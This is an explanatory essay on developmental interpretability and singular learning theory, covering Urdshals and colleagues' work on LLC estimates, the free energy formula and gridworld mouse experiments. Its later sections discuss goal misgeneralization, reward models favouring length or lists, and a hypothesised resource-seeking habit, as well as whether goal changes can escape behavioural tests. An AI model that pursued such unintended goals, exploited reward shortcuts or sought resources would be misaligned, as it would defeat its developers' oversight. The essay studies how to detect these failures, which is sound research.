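# Einar Urdshals on how developmental interpretability could serve AI alignment

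## Why Urdshals wants to study models while they are learning

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Most research on the insides of neural networks tries to work out how a finished model computes its answers. Developmental interpretability instead follows the model through training and looks for the points where its way of solving the task changes. Its proponents want to use it for AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what a human wants.

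Einar Urdshals works on developmental interpretability at Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to AI safety. The central claim of his joint work is that a model late in training may run a different algorithm, not just a better version of the earlier one. If so, a developer who tests only the finished model learns how it behaves on the tests, but not when or why its goals formed.

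Urdshals is a theoretical physicist by training, and his publications listed at Chalmers are about how dark matter would interact with electrons in detector materials. He spoke about developmental interpretability at EAGxNordics 2025, an effective altruism conference. The written case for studying models while they are learning is in the discussion section of *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026). Chris Elliott, Urdshals and David Quarel contributed equally to that paper, so the position is joint.

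### Loss, reward and regret

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, such as the label for a picture or the word that follows a stretch of text. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. Each step draws a random batch of examples, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss on that batch, and moves all the parameters slightly that way. Repeating these steps produces an algorithm that nobody wrote.

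In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards rather than by copying right answers. It observes its situation, acts, and sometimes receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, turning each observation into a probability for each possible action.

Elliott and colleagues use a simulated mouse in an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and a discount factor shrinks that reward the longer the mouse takes. With a discount factor of 0.98, cheese after 10 steps is worth about 0.83 and cheese after 20 steps about 0.68. Regret is the best achievable expected reward minus the current policy's expected reward, so it is zero for a perfect mouse. A mouse that always takes 20 steps where 10 would do has a regret of about 0.15.

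Regret plays the role here that loss plays in supervised learning, and SGD can lower it by making actions that were followed by high reward more probable. But the agent learns from experience generated by its own policy, so a mouse that rarely goes right will seldom discover cheese on that side.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a network can reach a given loss by memorizing its training data, which uses a relatively large share of its weights, or by finding a general solution, which uses few. We can't distinguish the two by their training loss, though they may behave very differently on new data.

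### What the local learning coefficient measures

Conversely, many parameter settings give the same behavior. Take a toy model that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. Only the product matters, so *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 give the same function as *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, and so do infinitely many other pairs. Neural networks have a lot of this redundancy, which breaks the assumptions of classical statistics. Singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, describes Bayesian learning in such models. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every parameter setting and updates these probabilities as data come in.

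It helps to picture the loss as the height of a landscape laid out over the possible parameter settings. In the classical case the lowest point is the bottom of a bowl. With redundant parameters it is more like a valley with a level floor, or several valleys crossing. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes this shape around one setting by way of volume. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε worse. For small ε,

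*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(*m*−1)

where λ is the LLC, *c* is a constant and *m* is a whole number that supplies a minor correction.

Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its loss is *a*² + *b*², so both matter. The settings with a loss within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, and λ is 1. If the loss is *a*² alone, *b* is redundant, the good settings form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is 1/2. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc to 1% of its area and the strip to 10%. A lower LLC thus means that more nearby settings do about as well. A steeper loss has a smaller *c* but the same λ.

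In SLT, a low LLC means a simple solution, in the sense that it takes a shorter message to transmit the trained model to someone else. A solution with a low LLC fills more of the parameter space, so its parameters can be stated less precisely. Urdshals and colleagues tested this connection on Pythia, a family of open language models, using versions with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed the models, for instance by storing each weight more coarsely, and measured how much compression the models could take before the loss rose past a set limit. Models with higher estimated LLCs generally tolerated less compression. For coarser storage, the relation was close to linear over a large part of training.

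That is decent evidence that LLC estimates track how much information the weights hold, even in networks far too large for anyone to calculate the true value. But the LLC is a single number, so it can show that a solution became more complex without showing what the solution is for.

### A sorting model that changed its method

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), Einar and Jasmina Urdshals tried the developmental approach on a small supervised problem. They trained a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to sort ten numbers. It had one layer with two attention heads, components that select which parts of the input to draw on.

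The model learned to sort within about the first hundred steps, and the loss levelled off. At first the two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. As they later divided the range between them, the loss dropped again and the LLC fell, meaning the model became simpler. This happened even without weight decay, a common technique that pushes weights toward zero and that researchers often credit with simplifying networks.

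The outcome depended on the spacing of the numbers in the data. In the standard lists, neighboring numbers in the sorted order were 4.7 apart on average. When the experimenters reduced this gap to about 2.2 and made it vary less, the model first developed the division of labor and then lost it. One head ended up copying every number while the other partly counteracted the copying, an arrangement called copy-suppression. This model did considerably worse than the standard one on kinds of lists it had not been trained on.

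Urdshals and Urdshals credit the developmental view with the discovery. Seeing a model form one arrangement and then lose it suggested to them that the gaps were responsible, and the final weights alone would not have revealed the earlier arrangement. They also found that further training on small-gap lists turned a range-dividing model into a copy-suppressing one, but further training on the standard lists did not turn it back. So two models most recently trained on the same data can work differently inside because their earlier training differed.

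This is a toy setting, and sorting involves no goals. They tried three random seeds for the baseline and did not check systematically for seed dependence. All work of this kind is also limited because the LLC is strictly defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a model in mid-training is never quite at one. Researchers therefore trust whether the estimate rises or falls more than they trust its value.

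### The 2023 agenda

The idea of using such changes for alignment is older than Urdshals's papers. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, established the research agenda and later co-authored both the compression and the reinforcement learning work with Urdshals. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023) set out the agenda after a first meeting of SLT and alignment researchers. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an organism through the key steps in its growth from an embryo.

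The agenda centers on phase transitions, rapid changes from one period of roughly stable behavior to another. Its proponents wanted to detect when a network's structure changes during training, locate the change in a subset of the weights, and interpret it in the context of what the network already computes. At the least, this would tell evaluators and other interpretability researchers when and where to look. In the best case, developers could step in before misaligned values or dangerous capabilities such as deceptiveness formed, or abort the run. *Announcing Timaeus*, the group's founding statement from October 2023, repeats this hope in nearly the same words.

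The case for studying models during training is practical. The finished weights and the inputs determine how a model will act, so in principle researchers could study those alone, and nothing in the agenda denies this. But a large network is very hard to take apart all at once, and it may be easier to understand one change at a time. Researchers who intervene during training can also act before the unwanted structure exists.

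Whether this works depends on how networks actually grow, and *Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists four ways it could fail:

- Only a small fraction of the important structures form in transitions, and the rest build up gradually.
- Transitions happen almost constantly, with no good way to sort the important ones from the others.
- Many transitions involve most of the network, so that researchers have to reinterpret the whole of it every time.
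- The structures that form are so isolated from each other that they do not add up to an understanding of the final model.

The founders of Timaeus included the first of these worries, how common transitions are, in the strongest critique they knew. A commenter on *Announcing Timaeus* objected that researchers often say "phase transition" when they have seen only an S-shaped loss curve, which can arise without any transition in the physicist's sense. The reply was that SLT describes a sudden shift in the probabilities of a Bayesian learner, which is different from a sudden change in one training run, though nobody had yet established such shifts in networks beyond toy size.

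### From data to structure to behavior

The 2023 agenda describes what to look for but explains little about why misaligned values would form. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) offers an argument for why they would. Urdshals is not an author, but the paper cites his sorting work and shares two authors with the reinforcement learning paper.

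To align a model today, developers may fine-tune it on selected examples of good conduct, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between outputs steer the training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that these and related methods all work by changing the effective data from which the model learns. The data shape the loss landscape, the landscape guides SGD toward some internal structure, and that structure determines how the model acts in situations that were not in its training. Developers control the data and can test the model's behavior, but they understand little of what happens in between.

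Many parameter settings can usually fit the training data equally well, and some of them solve the problem in different ways. Two models can therefore match on every training example and pass the same evaluations while running different algorithms, which lead them to behave differently after deployment. More tests reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it for a system that will face situations its testers did not foresee.

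Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that the problem remains even if the data do single out the intended behavior as the best. Human values involve many edge cases, and a shortcut that complies on most inputs may be much simpler to represent. They answer the objection that trial and error has served machine learning well so far by pointing to the steam engine. Engineers built steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics once higher pressures and temperatures began to cause fatal accidents. The analogy makes it plausible that theory will matter for safety, but it isn't evidence that the theory will be ready in time. They also accept that the understanding needed for safety may be intractable.

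If researchers understood the middle of the chain, they could try to work backwards through it. *SLT for AI Safety*, a later statement of the program, proposes turning constraints on the algorithm a model learns into changes to its training data. The sorting experiment is a very small example of the forward direction, from gaps between numbers in the data to the roles of attention heads.

### Two views of training

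Most interpretability research has dealt with supervised learning. But as Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, companies now widely deploy agents trained by reinforcement learning, especially for coding. The stagewise paper contrasts two pictures of how such agents are trained.

On what Elliott and colleagues call the standard view, policies early in training resemble later ones, which refine and add to them. On this view, an agent falls short of the best policy because the optimizer was flawed or the computing power ran out. On the SLT-informed view, an early policy can differ in kind from a later one, and a phase transition can replace the underlying algorithm. An agent may then also fall short because a simpler policy outcompetes the better one at the current amount of experience. Watanabe's free energy formula,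 which weighs regret against complexity, gives the condition under which this happens.

Which of these views is right affects how useful it is to test a model in the middle of training. If later policies only refine earlier ones, then a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) is an early version of the final agent, and good conduct there is fair evidence of good conduct later. If a transition can replace the algorithm, that evidence holds only until the next transition. Bad conduct at a checkpoint may then also come from a stable policy with its own aim, rather than from a half-learned version of the right one.

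Elliott and colleagues describe the standard view as implicit and underdeveloped, and they cite nobody who defends it in this form, so it serves partly as a contrast to the SLT-informed view. The SLT-informed view is also easier to support, because it is only that policies *can* differ in kind, and a few clear cases would be enough to show this. In their gridworld, the mouse first heads for the top-left corner, where the cheese lies more often than in any other cell, and only later heads for the cheese itself. This looks like such a case, but a defender of the standard view could reply that the later policy merely adds moves to the earlier one. Behavior alone will not settle that dispute, which is the reason for measuring what happens in the parameters.

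## How a simpler policy with the wrong goal can win during training

SGD on a deep network is hard to analyze directly, so Elliott and colleagues first work out which policies an ideal Bayesian agent would favor after a given amount of experience. They then ask whether SGD does something similar. They have a theorem about the Bayesian agent, but their claim about SGD is a conjecture, which they tested in an experiment on the mouse.

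### A posterior made from rewards

An ordinary Bayesian learner raises the probability of parameter settings that made the data likely. But a policy gives probabilities for actions and doesn't predict rewards, so it isn't obvious how a reward should change the probability of a policy. Elliott and colleagues borrow a rule from control theory that makes probability proportional to e^(−cost).

Each data point is a trajectory, the record of one full episode. Its regret is the highest expected return from that starting position minus the return the agent actually got.

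Earlier versions of the agent produced most of these trajectories, so their average cost describes those versions rather than the candidate policy. Elliott and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which multiplies each trajectory's cost by the ratio of its probability under the candidate policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. Suppose a trajectory goes left at two steps, and the old policy went left with probability 0.5 at each step while the candidate would do so with probability 0.8. The ratio is (0.8/0.5)² = 2.56. The environment's probabilities cancel out of this ratio, so the calculation requires no model of the environment.

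The average of the weighted costs, *G*ₙ(*w*), is an unbiased estimate of the regret at parameter setting *w*. The generalized posterior after *n* trajectories is

*p*(*w* | data) ∝ φ(*w*) · e^(−*n*·*G*ₙ(*w*))

where φ is the prior, the probabilities before any data. If two settings start out equally probable and have estimated regrets of 0.10 and 0.15, then after 100 trajectories the better one is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable.

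### The free energy formula

On that comparison, the lower regret always wins. But a kind of policy corresponds to a region of parameter settings, and its total probability also depends on how many good settings that region contains.

After *n* trajectories, the settings that contribute most are those with regret within roughly 1/*n* of the region's best. The volume formula for the LLC says how much space they take up: it shrinks approximately as *n*^(−λ). The region's total probability is therefore roughly e^(−*nG*) · *n*^(−λ), where *G* is its lowest regret. Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy,

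*F* ≈ *nG* + λ log *n*

and the region with the lower *F* has more of the probability. The regret term grows in proportion to *n* and the complexity term only with its logarithm, so complexity counts for relatively more when data are scarce.

Now take a simple policy and a better but more complex one. Let δ*G* be the extra regret of the simple policy and δλ the extra LLC of the complex one. The simple policy has the lower free energy as long as

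δλ > (*n* / log *n*) · δ*G*

and the two change places at the critical data set size *n**, where *n**/log *n** = δλ/δ*G*.

For example, the estimated LLCs of the mouse's first two phases differ by 97.8. If the simpler policy had 0.1 more regret (an invented figure), *n**/log *n** would be 978, which with natural logarithms puts the switch at an *n** of about 8,900 trajectories. At 1,000 trajectories, the simpler policy's regret penalty is 100 higher but its complexity penalty is 676 lower, so it is favored. At 20,000, its regret penalty is 2,000 higher and its complexity penalty only 969 lower, so the other policy is favored. If the regret gap were 0.01, the switch would come at about 114,000 trajectories.

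The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. In this example, the odds go from about 7,000 to 1 for the simple policy 100 trajectories before the switch to about 7,000 to 1 against it 100 trajectories after. Elliott and colleagues call this kind of switch a Bayesian phase transition.

These numbers only illustrate the formula and do not predict when the switch happens in training. In the experiment, the agent collected 9,600 trajectories for each step of SGD, so a switch at 8,900 trajectories would fall within the first step. The agent actually took hundreds of steps to reach its second phase.

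### When more data helps

If δ*G* is above zero, enough data will favor the better policy. If δ*G* is zero, meaning both policies do equally well in training, the regret terms cancel and the simple policy leads by δλ log *n*. That lead grows with every trajectory, so more data of the same kind only favors the simple policy further.

The mouse example shows how a developer could end up in either situation. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn the same reward. Elliott and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent trained this way learned to go to the corner, even when the cheese was elsewhere. If the cheese is sometimes elsewhere during training, the corner policy earns less reward only in those episodes. Halving their share halves δ*G* and slightly more than doubles *n**. A developer who suspects that an agent has learned the wrong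 goal should therefore look for situations in which the two goals require different actions, and add more of them to the training data.

### Three alignment problems

Elliott and colleagues connect the formula to alignment by setting a limit on regret and calling any policy above it misaligned. The available compute limits *n*, and therefore *n*/log *n*. A misaligned policy can win if its LLC is lower than the optimal policy's by more than *n*/log *n* times the allowed regret gap. At a million trajectories, *n*/log *n* is about 72,000, so a policy with 0.01 more regret would need an LLC at least 724 lower. The danger is therefore greatest when the misaligned policy is far simpler than the optimal one or has almost the same regret in training.

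Elliott and colleagues mainly apply the formula to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent does well in training but competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Earlier researchers had suggested that a bias toward simplicity causes this, and the formula makes that suggestion quantitative. Of the three applications, this is the only one they tested at all. In their gridworld, the earlier, corner-seeking phase had a lower estimated LLC than the cheese-seeking one. Had they stopped one of their runs at step 2,000, the agent would have preferred the corner. Whether that counts as misaligned depends on what the designer wanted, and they call goal misgeneralization only "arguably" an example of the effect.

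The next application is to reward models, which learn from people's preferences how to score outputs and then supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better, or that people like lists, because these patterns are easier to represent than real quality. If the shortcut fits the preference data about as well as real quality does, the supervised version of the formula predicts that training will favor it. Training a policy against this reward model then amplifies the bias. Other researchers have documented the preference for length and lists, but Elliott and colleagues did not measure the LLC of any reward model, so their explanation for this preference is a suggestion.

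They also suggest how training could produce an agent that seeks resources. If an agent is trained in many different environments, the optimal policy recognizes each one and tailors its actions to it. But acquiring resources or control helps in many environments, and a general habit of acquiring them may be simpler to represent than a long list of tailored strategies. The habit could then win despite having higher regret. The usual argument for instrumental convergence is that an agent will seek resources because they help it reach almost any goal. Here the agent would seek them even where doing so lowers its reward. The argument is weakest in claiming that the habit is simpler, since an agent still has to work out what counts as a resource in each environment and how to get it. No experiment has tested this.

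All three applications treat the optimal policy as the safe one. Elliott and colleagues take this premise from existing theoretical work on alignment, where any guarantees assume that the agent comes close enough to a safe optimum. If the reward is flawed, however, the lowest-regret policy may be an elaborate way of exploiting the flaw, and the simpler policy that came before it may have been harmless. Training the agent past *n** would then make its behavior worse.

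### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that no trajectory can earn more than the best expected return from its starting position, so an agent can't exceed that return through luck. This holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy.

Elliott and colleagues thank Edmund Lau for finding an error in their original formulation of this assumption. The January 2026 version of the paper required only that optimal policies almost always receive the optimal return. If an agent must choose between a certain reward of 1 and a coin flip between 0 and 1.5, the best policy takes the certain reward and always gets 1, which meets the January condition. But a policy that gambles will sometimes get 1.5, more than the best policy gets, and the corrected assumption excludes this case. So the theorem does not cover tasks in which a bad decision can turn out better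 than a good one by luck, and Elliott and colleagues say that extending the theorem further will take new techniques.

A more awkward condition for the alignment argument is that a policy that is worse than optimal can enter the formula only if it sits at a local minimum of regret, where no small change to the parameters makes the agent better off. The theorem also requires *relative finite variance* at that point. Roughly, the noise in comparing a nearby setting with the minimum has to shrink along with the true difference in regret. Otherwise the landscape the learner estimates from its trajectories may not have the shape the LLC describes.

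This follows from the assumption about luck only for the best policies, so someone has to check it separately for each local minimum that falls short of them. The simple policy with the wrong goal is such a minimum whenever it earns less reward in training than the best policies. A plateau in training might not be a minimum, since learning can also slow down near a saddle point, where moving in some direction would still lower the loss.

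The formula also leaves out terms that matter unless *n* is large. One is the prior, and Elliott and colleagues note that changing it could delay or remove a transition. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes a stronger criticism, arguing that because neural networks have so many parameters, the error at finite data could be very large, even exponentially large in something like the number of parameters.

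### From the Bayesian learner to SGD

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem is about the posterior, which spreads probability over all parameter settings, while SGD has only one at a time. To relate the two, Elliott and colleagues treat all the trajectories SGD has used so far as the Bayesian learner's data. They say the exact relationship remains an open problem.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) proposes the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis as a link between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. According to this hypothesis, when SGD moves from one plateau to another, the posterior has a corresponding transition between the same two regions.

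Chen and colleagues studied a tiny network that compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its solutions look like regular polygons. The five-sided solution has an LLC of 7, while the six-sided one has an LLC of 8.5 and a lower loss. The free energy formula predicted that the posterior would switch from five sides to six at about 600 data points. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, they saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula can work with modest amounts of data, at least in a supervised model small enough for the LLC to be calculated exactly.

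SGD followed the same general pattern, moving from simple solutions with high loss to complex solutions with low loss. The analysis supported a Bayesian antecedent for all but two of the transitions Chen and colleagues listed, and was inconclusive for those two. But they never saw SGD switch from five sides to six, although 1,000 training examples were enough for the posterior to favor six. They suggest that such a step may be very improbable, and that in general two regions may be too far apart, or the barrier between them too high, for SGD to move from one to the other.

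Under the hypothesis, the transitions SGD makes have Bayesian counterparts, but SGD may not make every transition that the posterior does. This is a concern for alignment because an agent could keep pursuing a simple wrong goal well after the point where, according to the formula, a better policy should have replaced it.

In an interview with Filan (2024), *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, who co-authored both papers, said that the step from the posterior to SGD has no rigorous justification and that he did not expect one soon. He had more confidence in the comparison when two solutions are similar than when they are far apart in parameter space. He also expected the missing proof to matter less if LLC estimates kept matching the structures that researchers find by other means, because the LLC is meaningful in its own right as a measure of how the loss responds to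 perturbations of the weights. This is a reasonable defense of using the LLC to detect change, but it gives less support to the claim that a simpler policy will win, which depends on SGD favoring the same solutions as the posterior.

### Skalse's criticism

The best-known criticism of this use of SLT came from the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), he argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalize (do well on data they have not seen). He pointed out that a low LLC does not necessarily make the function itself simple.

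Skalse's example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to the fourth degree. The coefficient of *x*⁴ is a product of five parameters, while the coefficients of lower powers are products of fewer. Both *x*² and *x*⁴ fit the single data point (1, 1). According to Skalse, this arrangement gives *x*⁴ the lower LLC, so the learner will tend toward the solution that most people would call more complicated. He also objected that SLT's results hold in the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains why learners generalize.

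In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet was unsure about the calculation in an earlier version of the example, but agreed that one can build a model of this sort. He replied that the LLC measures how hard a function is to represent in a particular model, and was never meant to measure the complexity of the function itself. He thought SLT was close to explaining how models with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so. Skalse said that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet accepted that some popular accounts of SLT had led readers to believe it explained more than it does.

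Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed Skalse's further claim that SLT ignores how parameters map to functions. He noted that the LLC depends on that map, which is why the odd parameterization produces an odd result. Murfet said of the infinite-data limit that only experiments could show whether the formula is useful at realistic sizes, and he pointed to the polygon results.

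Oddly, Skalse, the critic, regards Bayesian learning and SGD as similar in practice, whereas Murfet, the proponent, thought the difference was probably bigger. Skalse also allowed that SLT might give a good account of phase changes, which is the part Elliott and colleagues rely on.

Skalse's criticism undermines guessing the LLC from a description in words. "Go to the corner" sounds simpler than "go to the cheese", and in the gridworld the estimates agreed. "Gather resources" may sound simpler than a list of tailored strategies, but whether it has the lower LLC depends on the network, so applying the free energy formula requires estimates of both LLCs. The criticism doesn't affect the formula itself, which compares LLCs rather than how simple policies seem to people. The general worry about wrong goals also remains. In Skalse's own explanation of generalization, simple functions correspond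 to exponentially more parameter settings than complex ones, so a simple wrong goal that fits the training data would also do well under that explanation.

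## What the experiments detected when a model changed stage

According to the free energy formula, an agent's regret should drop and its LLC should rise when it moves to a better policy. Researchers had looked for such stages in supervised learning before anyone checked this in reinforcement learning.

### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two small transformers and estimated the LLC at checkpoints during training. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression from examples. Each prompt contained inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the output for a new input.

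The researchers divided each model's training into five stages, with boundaries at the plateaus where the LLC curve briefly stopped rising or falling. They then looked for what had changed in the model during each stage.

In the first 900 steps, the language model learned which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow the current one. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, certain attention heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token. By step 17,000, heads in the second layer were using this to continue repeated patterns, so that after a rare first name the model would predict the surname that had followed it earlier in the text. Earlier researchers had named this combination of heads an induction circuit. Its heads had begun to exchange information before step 6,500, when the circuit was not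 yet visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

The LLC rose in some stages, as the theory suggests, but it fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the first half of the induction circuit was forming. In the regression model it fell for much longer, from step 40,000 to step 320,000. By step 40,000, that model had first learned to answer zero, the best guess without using the examples, and then learned to use them. During that time when the LLC was falling, the model kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs. Many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero, so its output no longer depended on many of the other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall.

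The free energy formula allows for such falls in the LLC when the loss stays the same. But the LLC rises in the transitions the formula is usually used to explain, and Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of the falls an open problem. Someone who watched only for a rising LLC would have missed the stages in which the regression model became less robust.

Training with other random seeds gave similar stages. In the regression model, standard measures of the loss landscape's curvature did not show the clear boundaries that the LLC did. However, the experimenters found no significant change in the last stage of either model, and they did not establish that the changes in geometry caused the changes in structure. The journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland et al., 2025), is more cautious than the preprint. It drops "Drives" from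 the title and refers to "suggestive evidence" of a link.

### How to estimate an LLC

The definition of the LLC involves the volume of good parameter settings near a given one, which nobody can measure directly in a network with many parameters. Researchers instead use a random walk that starts at the checkpoint. Each step of the walk combines a push toward lower regret, a pull back toward the checkpoint, and some random noise. The estimate is

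λ̂ = *nβ* · (average regret along the walk − regret at the checkpoint)

where *nβ* is a constant that sets how strongly the walk avoids regret. If many nearby settings do about as well as the checkpoint, the noise mostly carries the walk to other good settings. The average regret then rises little, and the estimate is low.

This gives the right answer in the two-parameter example. Suppose the regret is *a*² and *b* is redundant. Without the pull, the walk visits each value of *a* with probability proportional to e^(−*nβ*·*a*²), so the average of *nβ*·*a*² is 1/2. Since *b* adds nothing, the estimate equals the LLC, 1/2. If the regret is *a*² + *b*², each parameter contributes 1/2 and the estimate is 1.

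The pull is meant to keep the walk near the checkpoint, but it distorts the estimate. Elliott and colleagues set *nβ* to 1,000 and the strength of the pull to 200. A direction in which regret rises as *a*² then contributes 0.45 to the estimate instead of 0.5, and one in which it rises as 0.01*a*² contributes only 0.05. The estimate therefore depends partly on how steep the landscape is, although the LLC itself does not. The distortion disappears as *nβ* grows.

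Researchers also have to tune the walk. If the pull is weak and *nβ* is high, the walk may train the agent further, lowering its regret below the checkpoint's. If the pull is too weak and *nβ* is too low, the walk can drift to settings where the agent behaves like any bad policy. Elliott and colleagues note that this is a greater danger in reinforcement learning, because regret has a ceiling, while the usual loss for a language model can grow without limit and so still carries information about bad settings. If the pull is too strong, the walk stays so close to the checkpoint that noise hides the rise in regret.

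Even a well-tuned sampler of this kind is probably biased. With a fixed step size, it is known to settle on a slightly wrong distribution even in simple bowl-shaped landscapes. Theorems exist for steps that shrink over time, but they rest on assumptions that neural networks typically violate. Elliott and colleagues leave open how large the bias is.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Each estimate in the gridworld used 5 walks of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 levels (placements of the mouse and the cheese) at every step, for a total of 144 million levels. The agent trained on 9,600 trajectories per step, so measuring one checkpoint took as many episodes as 15,000 steps of training. This is feasible in a tiny grid, but would not be for an agent whose every episode is a long programming task.

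### The mouse and the cheese

The main results in the November 2026 version of the paper come from 25 training runs that differed only in their random seed. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the other 60% it was equally likely to be in any cell. The discount factor was 0.98. There are only 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese on the 11-by-11 grid, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret of each policy exactly.

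After a brief random start, the mouse typically went through these phases:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Average rise in regret along the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes up or left with equal probability | 28.4 | 0.028 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, taking the cheese if it can do so on the way | 126.2 | 0.126 |
| 3 | Goes to the cheese by a shortest path | 328.7 | 0.329 |

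At each transition the regret dropped sharply and the LLC estimate jumped, as the theory predicted. An earlier version of the paper, whose means differ from these by little more than 1, gives standard deviations of 6.4, 46.5 and 84.7. Individual estimates from different phases can therefore overlap, even though the averages are well separated. An estimate of 200 is about one and a half standard deviations above the mean for phase 2 and about as far below the mean for phase 3, so it could easily come from either. A jump within a single run is more informative than the value at any one checkpoint.

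In phase 2 the mouse heads for the corner, but it also reaches the cheese by a shortest path if the cheese is neither below it nor to its right. That is true of about 29% of the random placements. Including the episodes where the cheese is in the corner anyway, the mouse succeeds 57.5% of the time. In the rest it walks to the corner and never gets the cheese.

The mouse already responds to the cheese before the last transition. It goes up when it is directly below the cheese and left when it is directly to the right. This gives some support to the standard view of training. The LLC estimates do not settle whether the network added a part to its old algorithm or replaced the whole algorithm, because they would rise in either case.

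Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. They detected all three phases in 23 of the 25 runs. Some agents trained with other discount factors and other mixtures of cheese positions skipped phase 2. With a discount factor of 0.99 and randomly placed cheese in 60% or 70% of episodes, agents always went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. With a discount factor of 0.98 and random placement in 70% of episodes, they did so in some runs.

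The incentives help explain this. In phase 1 the mouse wastes moves bumping into walls, but a discount factor close to 1 barely penalizes the delay, so there is less pressure to move to phase 2. The corner policy also earns less reward when the cheese is more often outside the corner.

The time of the first transition was surprisingly regular. If α is the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and γ the discount factor, the number of training steps from phase 1 to phase 2 was close to

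−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

which gives about 990 steps for the main setting. The formula was off by at most 9.1%. But it is a line fitted to the results afterwards, and nobody derived it from the free energy formula, which does not say how many SGD steps a transition should take.

### Is the LLC just regret under another name?

Because the LLC estimate is calculated from regret, Elliott and colleagues checked whether it only repeats what the regret curve already shows. They tested the simplest case, in which the LLC is a linear function of regret. The LLC would then rise by the same amount per unit of regret removed at both transitions. In the 23 runs with all three phases, the two rates differed. If the relation were linear, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times (*t* = 4.74).

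This rules out a linear relationship between the LLC estimate and regret, but not a nonlinear one. Changes within the phases are better evidence that the estimate depends on more than regret. In the second half of phase 2, and again in phase 3, the estimate slowly fell while the policy and its regret hardly changed, which would not happen if the estimate depended on regret alone. Elliott and colleagues think that SGD was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy, much as the regression transformer became simpler after it had learned its task.

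The LLC also does not just track the size of the weight vector, which grew steadily from about 70 to 77 during training, while the LLC had both jumps and slow declines.

### Could it reveal a hidden goal?

For alignment, the most important question is whether the LLC can reveal a change of goal that does not show in behavior. Elliott and colleagues tested this by repeating the estimates with the cheese always in the top-left corner. On those levels, the phase 2 and phase 3 policies both go straight to the cheese and so have zero regret.

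In January 2026 they said that the LLC revealed the last transition even there, and described the transition as invisible to behavioral metrics. This is possible in principle because the LLC estimate depends on how the agent performs after small changes to its weights. Such changes might disrupt an agent that works out its direction from the position of the cheese more than one that goes up and left almost regardless of what it sees. The two agents would then have different LLCs despite behaving equally well, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

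The abstracts of the later versions omit the claim. In the November appendix, Elliott and colleagues write that the transition is "frequently visible" on corner-only levels, as a spike in the LLC estimate or a rapid change in its slope. They don't say how often, and they add that the estimates varied much more than before, both within and between runs. Better settings for the random walk might reduce this variation, but they did not pursue that.

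This is a much weaker result. A spike in the LLC suggests that something changed at that point in training, but afterwards the LLC may no longer differ between the two policies. With so much variation between runs, it would also be hard to know which spikes marked a transition without already knowing when it happened.

An observer would miss the transition only by keeping the cheese in the corner. Moving it to the bottom right would expose the difference in a single episode, without 144 million levels. Even that test was unnecessary here, because regret on the ordinary training levels dropped at the same transition.

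The experiment therefore does not cover the case that worries alignment researchers most, in which an agent's goal changes while its training reward stays the same and nobody knows which test would reveal the change. Elliott and colleagues suggest next training agents in mazes and estimating the LLC on kinds of levels absent from training.

### Known phases and unknown ones

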